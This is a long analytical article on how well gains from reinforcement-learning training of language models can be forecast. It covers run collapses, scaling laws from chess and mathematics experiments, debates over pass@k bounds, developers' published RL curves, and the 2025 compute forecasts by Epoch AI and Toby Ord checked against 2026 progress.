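### Runs that collapse

Khatri and colleagues found that instability often came with truncation, where the model reaches the length limit before finishing a solution. In runs with their standard batch size, training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of solutions hit the limit, and performance did not recover without intervention. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's failed in this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. With Khatri and colleagues' own recipe, truncation on the smaller model stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. They recommend tracking truncation as a warning sign.

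Other failures came without that sign. GSPO, an alternative loss function, made runs diverge partway through on several occasions. Restarting from an earlier saved copy worked for the smaller model, but Scout became unstable again after repeated restarts. Khatri and colleagues looked for a programming error and found none.

Several groups have since traced collapses to a numerical cause. RL systems normally use one program to generate solutions quickly and another to compute the updates. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even though the model is identical. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared two runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in whether the generator matched the training program exactly. The ordinary run improved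 until step 280, then its AIME score fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. The matched run kept improving and reached 53.4%. A rising curve fitted to the first 280 steps of the ordinary run would have predicted further gains.

The 30-billion-parameter test used a basic algorithm without the usual limits on each update, to make the cause easier to see. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, which has such limits, also failed. Its training reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and fell to almost zero after step 1,665. A standard measure of how far the model was drifting stayed almost flat during the early decline, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. The right combination of existing corrections brought training close to that of the matched run.

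Commercial-scale training has the same problem. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a model that handles several kinds of media, describes what appears to be an extreme case, in which collapses began with a few tokens, or even one. The generating program gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the training program gave it about 0.01. Some remedies delayed the failure by only a few steps, but strict filtering of the affected data prevented it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) presents evidence that the mismatch changes as training proceeds. If it does, a stable early phase is weak evidence about the rest of the run.

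Chance can also determine whether a run succeeds. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports two runs that trained a model to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. The runs had the same configuration but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. One still had an accuracy of 84.4% at step 1,200, with answers 59% shorter, while the other collapsed midway. This training goal is more delicate than accuracy alone, but the collapse shows a risk that Khatri and colleagues' margin of 0.02 leaves out. That margin, based on three repeats, describes only how much the ceiling varies among runs that stay stable.

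### Are failures under-reported?

The published tests favour stable runs by design. Khatri and colleagues gave a design choice a longer run only if it had proved stable in a short one, which is a sensible way to find a good recipe. Their conclusion that stable recipes scale predictably may be right, but it gives little idea of how often a new recipe will be stable. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* scores a collapsed run by its best result before the collapse, so the collapse does not count as a failed forecast.

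Researchers report failed runs openly, but how often runs fail is harder to find. Khatri and colleagues describe several kinds of failure in their appendix but do not count how many of their runs failed. Collapse is a well-known problem that prompted the work on numerical mismatch, but researchers who study it choose settings in which it is likely. Few groups can afford to repeat a run of tens of thousands of GPU-hours to see whether it succeeds twice.

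Forecasts made partway through a run therefore probably succeed less often than the table suggests, but nobody can estimate the difference from published results. A failed forecast also doesn't always mean that the model ends up weaker than predicted. A developer whose run collapses can go back to a saved copy, repair the recipe and continue, as Khatri and colleagues did with their smaller model. The model may then reach the forecast score later and with more compute than the curve implied, or exceed it if the repair also raises the ceiling.

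## Can gains be predicted from the model before training starts?

Most of the forecasts described so far needed scores from early in an RL run, which leaves little time to prepare. A forecast based on the base model (the model before RL) could be made before RL begins, and one based only on the planned model size and pretraining data could be made before the base model exists. Researchers have tried several predictors, including pretraining loss, parameter count and the share of tasks the base model solves given many attempts.

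### Pretraining loss

The chess study by Shen and colleagues is the most complete attempt. Chess let them vary pretraining and RL together, which would cost too much with large language models. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to a billion parameters, on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play, so that they would generate several continuations before choosing a move, and applied RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 if all of a model's moves matched the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran RL on four of the sizes, between 20 and 680 million parameters, from several pretraining checkpoints of each, giving 36 combinations.

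Shen and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve to each run. They then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predict both its slope and the score at a reference amount of RL compute, and arrived at

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log10(C/Cref)

Here C is RL compute, Cref is 10²⁰ FLOP, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and L is the pretraining loss on games the model has not seen. The function f gives the score at the reference compute:

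f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85·L)

By this formula, a model with a loss of 0.55 would score about 14% on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and one with a loss of 0.50 would score about 24%. In the fit, the loss cannot fall below 0.412, however large the model and its training data, so the predicted score f cannot exceed about 68%.

Pretraining loss ranked the models almost perfectly by their score after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at the smallest reference compute tested and −0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. It also predicted the ceiling in the one case where the ceiling could be estimated, a set of ten 20-million-parameter models that differed only in how long they had pretrained. Their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower loss generally had higher ceilings. A ceiling measured on one model is therefore weak evidence of the ceiling for another model of the same size that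 has had more pretraining.

The slope g rises with the logarithms of both pretraining tokens T and parameters N, but more with T. Pretraining a model on ten times as many tokens raises its starting performance and adds 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to its gain from every tenfold increase in RL compute. Ten times as many parameters add 0.4 to 1.4 points to that gain. These ranges come from refitting the law with each model size left out in turn.

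Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time, refitting the formulas and predicting the missing run. The typical error was 1.0 point when they used the measured pretraining loss and 1.9 points when they also predicted the loss from N and T, using a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. A developer could make the second forecast before pretraining. In a harder test, the researchers left out all the runs of one size. The error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, the only one larger than every model in the fit, though only 3.4 times the size of the largest. In a further check, the law underestimated the scores of two runs of a 410-million-parameter model by about two and three points at the reference compute. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a forecast is used for early warning.

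The law predicts differences between models better than progress within a run. When Shen and colleagues predicted the loss from N and T, the median R² for individual runs was −0.86. A negative R² means a flat line at the run's average score would have fitted better than the forecast. They point out that some runs were nearly flat, so even a small error produces a very low R². The slope was also harder to predict than the score at the reference compute.

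### Dividing the budget

The same experiments show how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute used for RL in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When the budget was small, stopping pretraining earlier to do more RL did not improve results, because RL started from too weak a model. Once the budget was large, further pretraining added little and RL was the better use of compute. The fitted law gives a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. Many splits close to the best one scored almost the same, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend. If the trend holds for large language models, a forecast based on pretraining compute alone will miss a growing part of the gains.

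The trend applies to pass@1. In the larger chess models, RL left pass@16 almost flat or slightly reduced it, and additional pretraining often raised it more than RL did.

### From chess to mathematics

Shen and colleagues checked the pattern on one language model with about a billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They gave each version the same fine-tuning and then up to 3,000 steps of RL on about 25,000 problems. On 500 held-out problems, the versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of T. Shen and colleagues call this early evidence. All 14 versions had the same size and data mixture, so the check covers only the effect of longer pretraining.

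According to the paper, the fitted numbers are not predictions for language models, because chess has a vocabulary of 81 tokens, exact checking and no need for general knowledge. The trends may also change above a billion parameters, and the fit has the same limits as any log-linear fit.

The law also has no term for the content of the pretraining data. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) showed that this can matter more than model size. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL on competition-style mathematics problems. A four-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same tokens scored higher before and after RL, but gained no more from RL than the small one. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining, its gain from RL was much larger. A developer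 could make a similar change between model generations, and a forecast based on size and token count would not account for it.

### Model size

The evidence on larger models comes mainly from Tan and colleagues and their Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They found that the exponent k in their power law, which measures how efficiently a model learns, rises with the number of parameters N but levels off:

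k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the limit that k approaches as model size grows, and N0 is the size at which k reaches half that limit. One fit to the base models gives a Kmax of 0.135 and an N0 of 13.1 billion parameters. With these values, doubling the compute removes about 3% of the remaining errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, 6% for the 32-billion and 8% for the 72-billion. For a model of unlimited size, it would remove about 9%.

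Tan and colleagues' forecast of k for the largest model, based on the smaller ones, is 0.122. This is close to the 0.114 given by a fit that also uses the early training of the 72-billion-parameter model. But k determines only the slope of the curve. Its height depends on a second constant, E, for which they give no formula. A forecaster who knew only the new model's size could therefore estimate roughly how fast its errors should shrink, but not how large they would be at the start.

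The levelling-off is less certain than the formula suggests. Any fit of this formula produces a limit, and there was no Qwen2.5 model above 72 billion parameters to test it on. For the models Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, the estimate of N0 was 17 billion in one fit and 28 billion in another. An alternative S-shaped model in the paper's appendix estimates the total improvement available to each base model as 7 points at 3 billion parameters, 19 at 7 billion, 25 at 14 billion, 33 at 32 billion and 31 at 72 billion. This too suggests that the benefit of size stops growing, but the estimates use only the first 30% of training, when the ceiling is hard to determine.

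The constants do not carry over between model families. Kmax was 0.074 to 0.091 for Meta's Llama 3 models and 0.128 to 0.148 for the comparable Qwen models. Scout is another example of a larger model learning faster, as it passed the eight-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of that model's RL compute. But Scout's architecture and pretraining also differ, so size may not be the only reason.

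### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Loss and size predict an average score. For early warning, it would be more useful to know whether there are tasks that RL cannot teach a given model at all. The answer depends on what RL does to a model, which is disputed.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after RL at different numbers of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many. The paper concluded that RL mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) used much longer training and reported that the trained model could solve a wider range of problems, with the largest gains where the base model had done badly.

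If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's pass@k at a large k is an upper bound on what RL can achieve. A developer could then let the base model try each task a thousand times, using some inference compute, and treat any task it never solved as out of reach for RL. According to *ProRL*, a task that the base model fails a thousand times may still become solvable through RL, in which case the test would give the developer false reassurance.

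Cheng and colleagues found results in both directions. They gave their 14-billion-parameter model 1,024 attempts at each problem before RL, after RL on mathematics, and after RL on mathematics and programming. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, CodeContests contains programming problems, and BoxNet is a reasoning task that the base model rarely solves.

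| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@16 | Base, pass@1024 | Maths RL, pass@1 | Maths RL, pass@1024 | Maths and programming RL, pass@1 | Maths and programming RL, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 91.4 | 97.8 | 87.1 | 96.6 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 90.0 | 33.5 | 83.3 | 44.4 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 33.2 | 76.7 | 24.0 | 83.3 | 31.2 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 42.7 | 63.1 | 25.8 | 63.7 | 31.6 | 60.5 |
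| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 91.1 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 98.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 17.9 | 34.0 | 9.9 | 51.0 | 11.2 | 67.0 |

Pass@1 rose in every case. Pass@1024 fell on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but rose on AIME 2025 and BoxNet. On CodeContests it rose or fell depending on the training data. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on the mathematics problems, and its pass@1024 on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 60.0%.

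Some of these changes amount to only a few problems. AIME has 30 questions a year. After RL on mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model failed to solve two 2024 questions that the base model had solved three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. It gained two questions from 2025, one of which it solved only once. Neither change is statistically significant. The rise on BoxNet, from 34% to 51% or 67%, is too large to explain this way.

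The effect of RL also depends on the training that precedes it. Bansal and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter model with RL on school mathematics problems. When they did this directly after pretraining, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, RL still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning, rather than RL, narrows the range of solutions the model tries. However, 32 attempts is a small number for this debate, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' work caught up with the RL-trained models only at large k.

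Shen and colleagues could study this more directly because a chess model assigns a probability to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a correct move with an initial probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. Results from the same training run can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on how hard the test is.

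### Is pass@k of the base model a bound?

A weak version of the bound still holds, since pass@1 after RL is below the base model's pass@1024 throughout the table and for the Gemma model. But this bound is too loose to be of much use. On AIME 2024 it allowed any score up to 90%, while the trained models reached 33.5% and 44.4%. On a multiple-choice test like GPQA-Diamond it allows any score, because a model that guesses will eventually pick the right option. Guessing is a smaller problem on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a program guessing at random would still solve about 64% of the questions at least once in 1,024 attempts.

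A smaller k gives a tighter limit. The base model's pass@16 was also above every pass@1 score after RL, and on AIME 2025 it was only two points above the better of the two RL scores. But these models had trained for just 200 steps, and RL theory gives no reason why pass@16 should be a limit, so a longer run could exceed it.

The stronger version is that a problem the base model never solves will stay unsolved after training. Results on individual problems, each attempted 1,024 times, contradict this. On a CodeContests problem about finding the fewest operations that will turn on a row of lamps, the base model failed all 1,024 times, while the model trained on mathematics and programming succeeded 74 times. The reverse also happened on a problem about sums of differences, which the base model solved 375 times and the trained model never solved, because all its programs ran too slowly.

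These cases do not show that RL created a new ability. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability between existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, and that the effect is greatest on problems the model solves about once in k attempts. For example, if a base model uses a valid strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the rate to once in 100, the trained model will almost certainly find the same strategy in 1,024 attempts.

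A forecaster can't easily tell an absent ability from a very rare one, because both produce a row of failures. After 1,024 straight failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.29%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 straight failures, which would be very expensive for long tasks, such as working with software tools for hours. A nonzero pass@k for the base model can therefore show that an ability is already present and that RL could probably make it reliable, but a score of zero is weak evidence of safety.

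### Pass@k as a predictor

Pass@k might still be a useful predictor, even if it isn't a bound. Bansal and colleagues plotted pass@k before and after RL for models at different stages of pretraining, and the two generally rose together. They suggest using pass@k as a test of whether RL will work, since it takes little compute. It can't fully predict the result, because some of their earliest models improved with one random seed but not with another.

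The relationship between scores before and during RL can reverse when models differ in their fine-tuning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports 15 RL runs, three from each of five fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model. Pass@1 before RL had a correlation of −0.74 with the best pass@10 during RL, and the version with the highest pass@1 beforehand did worst. For pass@64 before RL, the correlation was +0.60. A likely explanation is that heavy fine-tuning makes a model repeat one kind of solution, which helps a single attempt but leaves RL with little variety to select from. The best predictor in that comparison was the variety in the model's output after ten steps of RL, with a correlation of +0.76. The sample is small, but the results suggest that ranking models by pass@1 before RL can be misleading.

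Gains on individual problems are even harder to forecast, but such forecasts are closer to what early warning needs. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-trained versions of two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Various groups had produced these versions using different data and algorithms. Duan considered only competition problems that the base model solved in at most about 10% of attempts, and examined which of them the post-trained versions solved more often.

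Different runs from the same base model largely agreed. From that agreement, Duan calculated that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain on each problem. The base model's own pass rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The probability that the base model assigned to a correct solution was a somewhat better predictor on some measures, as was the pass rate of a larger model from the same family, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. Even the best predictor or combination of predictors explained just 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains. Final accuracy was easier to predict, at 54% and 58%, which matches the finding in chess that the score at a fixed amount of RL compute is more predictable than the slope.

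The gains in another group's finished RL run predicted those in a new run better than all the pre-training signals combined. For new runs from the first base model, the average correlation was 0.52 using the finished run and 0.33 using the combined signals. For the second base model, the figures were 0.34 and 0.17. Part of this advantage came from measuring both runs against the same noisy estimate of the base model's score. With separate estimates, the finished run's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, but were still higher than those for the alternatives Duan tested in the same way.

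A developer can use an earlier RL run to anticipate the gains from a new one only if both runs start from the same base model. On problems that two different base models both sometimes solved, their gains had a correlation of only 0.25. A newly pretrained model therefore needs an RL run of its own before a developer can anticipate its gains this way.

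## What can outsiders forecast from frontier developers' curves?

The forecasts described so far used the base model, early scores from the run and an exact count of the compute, which outsiders usually lack for the most capable commercial models. Independent researchers and regulators have had to work from a few charts in launch videos, blog posts and technical reports. In 2025, researchers made two forecasts from such charts, and progress in 2026 provides a partial test of both.

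### OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI published two charts in September 2024 when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. One chart plots accuracy on AIME against training compute, and the other against inference compute. Accuracy rises in a fairly straight line on both. The compute axes are logarithmic, but OpenAI removed the numbers from them.

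The April 2025 launch video for o3 showed o1 and o3 on one chart. The final o3 had used ten times the compute of the final o1 and 10,000 times that of the earliest version of o1 shown. The presenters did not explain what kind of compute the axis measured. Epoch AI inferred that it was most likely RL compute alone, because the earliest o1 scored about 25%, which is implausibly high for a model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute.

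When a chart's logarithmic compute axis has no numbers, outsiders can still work out the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, provided they can tell what distance on the axis represents a tenfold increase. But they can't work out the absolute amount of compute, such as whether o3's last point represents 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations, so they can't tell how many more tenfold increases OpenAI could afford.

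The charts also omit the training tasks and any failed runs. They don't show whether the two models started from the same base model, or whether part of the gain came from longer answers, as it did for R1-Zero.

### Curves from Meta and Microsoft

Meta's April 2026 blog post *Introducing Muse Spark* includes two plots of RL progress. Pass@1 and pass@16 both rise log-linearly on the training tasks, and accuracy on held-out tasks rises smoothly. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning. But Meta doesn't name either set of tasks, and it plots progress against training steps rather than compute.

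The number of steps is a poor substitute for compute here. Longer solutions take more compute per step, so doubling the steps need not double the compute. Meta penalised the model for thinking too long, and on some tests, including AIME, its reasoning lengthened, then shrank sharply, then lengthened again. Meta also writes that large-scale RL is notoriously unstable, but it describes no failed runs. It tested its pretraining more rigorously, by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models, and concluded that its new method can match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

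Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, is much more open. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion process each token. The report opens with three curves, for AIME 2025, a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, and SWE-Bench Verified (a test of fixing faults in real software). It describes these as log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps.

A later chart shows that the scores on science and programming problems rose over more than one run. Early runs sometimes collapsed because of the numerical mismatch between the generating and training programs. Returning to a saved copy often didn't help, because the parameters had been damaged many steps before the scores fell. Microsoft AI instead took about a million successful solutions from the RL run, fine-tuned a base model on them and resumed RL from there. It calls this self-distillation, and also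 used it to carry progress over to newer base models.

The engineers also changed the recipe along the way, raising the maximum solution length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, lowering the learning rate at longer lengths and removing the length penalty for the last stage. The rising line therefore joins results from different runs, base models and settings. Anyone who extends it assumes that the engineers will keep finding repairs and improvements at the same rate. That may be reasonable, but the extended line doesn't show what more compute would do with everything else fixed.

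The AIME and SWE-Bench curves also don't directly predict how the finished model will score, because each tracks a different specialist model. Microsoft AI trained three specialists separately: one for science and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on solutions from all three, with science and competitive programming supplying 89% of the tokens, and finished with a short RL stage.

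Microsoft's count of training steps also leaves out the compute used on discarded attempts. For each problem, the model first makes 16 attempts, and the system drops the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them succeed. Problems that pass go through a full set of 128 attempts and a second filter.

| Curve | Compute axis | What the scores measure | Training tasks | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
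| o1, September 2024 | Logarithmic, no numbers | AIME | Not described | Not shown |
| o3, April 2025 | Logarithmic, relative amounts only | AIME | Not described | Not shown |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Training steps | Unnamed training and held-out tasks | Not described | Not shown |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | Training steps | Mathematics, programming, software repair | Described in detail | Restarts marked on the science and programming curve |

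### Epoch AI's forecast of compute

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year. It started from the estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were similar to o1's. The largest training runs had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, as the step from o1 to o3 suggested, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months, ignoring any growth in the largest runs.

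Estimates for other models did little to establish the starting point. Epoch AI estimated that RL took about 10²³ FLOP for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 10²⁰ for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both scored well, but they had first learned from solutions written by other reasoning models, so they may have needed less RL than a frontier model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on RL, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

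The figure for R1 was probably too high, since DeepSeek's own data suggest roughly 3 × 10²² to 9 × 10²² FLOP. With that range, the same calculation gives 9 to 18 months. Because the assumed growth is so fast, a tenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only three to five months. The forecast depends much more on whether one jump between two OpenAI models reflected a lasting trend.

Once RL compute had caught up and its growth had slowed to fourfold a year, a tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of three to five. On a log-linear curve, gains from RL compute would arrive four to seven times more slowly. Epoch AI wrote only that progress might slow at that point, but might also stay fast if compute had not driven most of the earlier gains.

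### Ord's comparison with inference

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used the slopes of the same OpenAI charts. He judged that each of the two o1 charts covers an almost exactly 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. More RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

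Ord treated the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% then takes 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. The o3 chart showed a similar rise, from about 26% to 88% as compute increased by a factor of 10,000, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord assumed the straight lines were the middle part of longer S-curves.

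He found some support on other tests. Because o3 had ten times the RL compute of o1, the rule implies that o1 should match o3 when allowed about three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's charts roughly showed this. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two benchmarks was also about threefold. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI had not disclosed the amount, so the comparison cannot confirm the rule.

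To compare RL with pretraining, Ord noted that each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the previous one. Earlier estimates suggested that matching one of these steps through inference would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord doubled the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, to estimate that matching it through RL would take about a million times the RL compute.

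This figure is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. Using the measured slope of 16.5 points instead of a rounded 15 gives about 280,000. The original estimate also assumes that what holds for AIME holds for general ability.

Ord's argument about cost requires only adding RL compute to pretraining compute. While RL compute was tiny compared with pretraining compute, a developer could multiply it by ten and barely increase the total cost. The table sets pretraining compute to 1.

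| RL compute | Total training compute | Effect of the last tenfold increase in RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

When RL and pretraining use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. In July 2025, xAI had shown a chart for its model Grok 4 that suggested the company had reached this point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. By his estimate, developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute, and they could not repeat this. He expected that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that scaling RL would no longer be cheap after that.

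*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's paper version of the essay, is more specific about future gains. It argues that most further gains from RL-trained reasoning models will require the models to use many times more reasoning tokens, which makes every use more expensive.

### Replies to Ord

In the online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that RL does more than substitute for inference compute. The reader argued that a model's score eventually stops rising however long the model thinks, and that RL raises the score at which this happens. As a test, the reader proposed comparing the finished Grok 4 with an early version that had a ten-thousandth of the RL. Ord's rule implies that the early version should match the finished model if it can use 100 times the inference compute, but the reader doubted that it would.

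Ord agreed in reply that RL lets models make good use of much longer chains of thought, which he had already called its main benefit. But he argued that the developer must then pay for those longer chains every time someone uses the model. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how much this expense would slow progress. The reader expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last, and expected customers to pay more for models that could do longer and more valuable tasks.

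This objection matters for forecasting dangerous abilities. If RL raises the level that extra inference can reach, a chart of scores at one inference budget will understate what further RL makes possible for someone willing to spend more. Epoch AI replied to Ord differently, arguing that the cost of achieving any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that is too expensive for most users when it first appears may therefore soon become affordable.

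Another reader found a gap in Ord's explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had linked it to how little a model learns from RL, which by his estimate provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. But a constant inefficiency cannot flatten a logarithmic curve. Suppose that a score S normally rises with compute C as

S = a + b · log10(C)

and that RL is F times less efficient, so that C operations have the effect of only C/F. Then

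S = a + b · log10(C/F) = a − b · log10(F) + b · log10(C)

The inefficiency lowers the whole line by b · log10(F), but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. The slope falls only if F grows during training.

The reader suggested several reasons why F might grow. Solutions get longer, so each score is spread over more tokens. A model that nearly always succeeds learns less from another success. A model may also start to overfit its training tasks, though more and better data would reduce this. The reader guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the RL compute, well below Ord's figure of a million times.

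For a developer whose RL and pretraining compute are already equal, the lower range would require total training compute to grow by 500 to 5,000 times. At fourfold growth a year, that would take about four and a half to six years. The growth required by Ord's figure would take nine and a half years.

Ord accepted the mathematical point and worked through the effect of longer solutions. DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero shows average solution length growing roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The compute used per step then grows in the same proportion, so total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, and 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if solution length stayed constant. More generally, if length grows as the number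 of steps to the power k, the slope is divided by k + 1.

The same calculation applies to developers' charts. A curve that is log-linear in steps can look twice as steep as it would if plotted against compute. Microsoft AI raised the maximum solution length sixteenfold during training, so a late step could use far more compute than an early one. Keeping solutions short during training may reduce this difference, and Microsoft's and Meta's length penalties partly do that.

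Another reply was that developers need not keep using extra inference compute for every answer, because they can let a model think at length, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. Microsoft's self-distillation does something similar with solutions from RL. The same reader pointed out that public comparisons between models mix changes in the base model, the later training and the test settings, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much each change contributed to a gain.

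### Were the compute forecasts right?

Epoch AI's forecast implied that RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about mid-2026. The Grok 4 chart suggests that RL compute at xAI equalled pretraining compute within two months of the forecast. This fits the prediction, but the chart covers only one company and shows how xAI divided its own compute, which is slightly different from matching the largest run anywhere.

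The 2026 publications do not settle the question for other developers. Meta reports only step counts. Microsoft AI gives enough hardware detail for a partial estimate. It pretrained its model on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and lost 51 hours, a tenth of the total time, to interruptions and slowdowns. The pretraining run therefore lasted about 510 hours and used about 4.2 million GPU-hours.

Microsoft's largest RL job used 4,864 of the newer GB300 chips, 4,096 of them for generating attempts. At that size, RL would use a tenth of pretraining's GPU-hours in three and a half days and match them in about five weeks. The report does not give how long the job ran, so RL could have used anywhere from a small fraction of pretraining's GPU-hours to more than all of them. Even a total in GPU-hours would only roughly indicate the number of operations.

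Ord's prediction that cheap scaling would end soon is equally hard to check. His arithmetic is correct, and once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, scaling RL another tenfold raises total training spending 5.5-fold. But outsiders don't know when most developers reached that point, or how much they have increased RL since.

### Did progress slow down?

Measured ability kept rising quickly through 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year, on a set of mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models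 now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply a doubling every 4.2 months, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of about four months for the earlier version of METR's chart. The new figure shows no slowdown from that, though an average rate might not show a slowdown in the last few months.

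Progress in mathematics was even more striking. When Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier AI had solved.

Epoch AI was therefore right that o3 was very likely not the limit of what reasoning models could do. The slowdown it thought possible had not appeared by November 2026. Ord was right to allow for a jump beyond GPT-5, but his suggestion that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence was too pessimistic about the following year's progress. In the discussion of his essay, he said he expected progress to slow, but described his main claim as narrower. The results of 2026 do not refute that claim, which was that growth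 in compute would contribute less to progress unless someone found a new way to use it.

### Why the results do not isolate RL compute

At Ord's rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, the 93-point rise on FrontierMath would need more than a million times the compute. Total training compute growing fourfold a year would have increased only about fivefold in those 14 months. Ord's rate comes from AIME and may not apply to FrontierMath, where scores could rise much faster once a model has the necessary skills. Or the rate may be about right, and most of the gain may have come from something other than RL compute.

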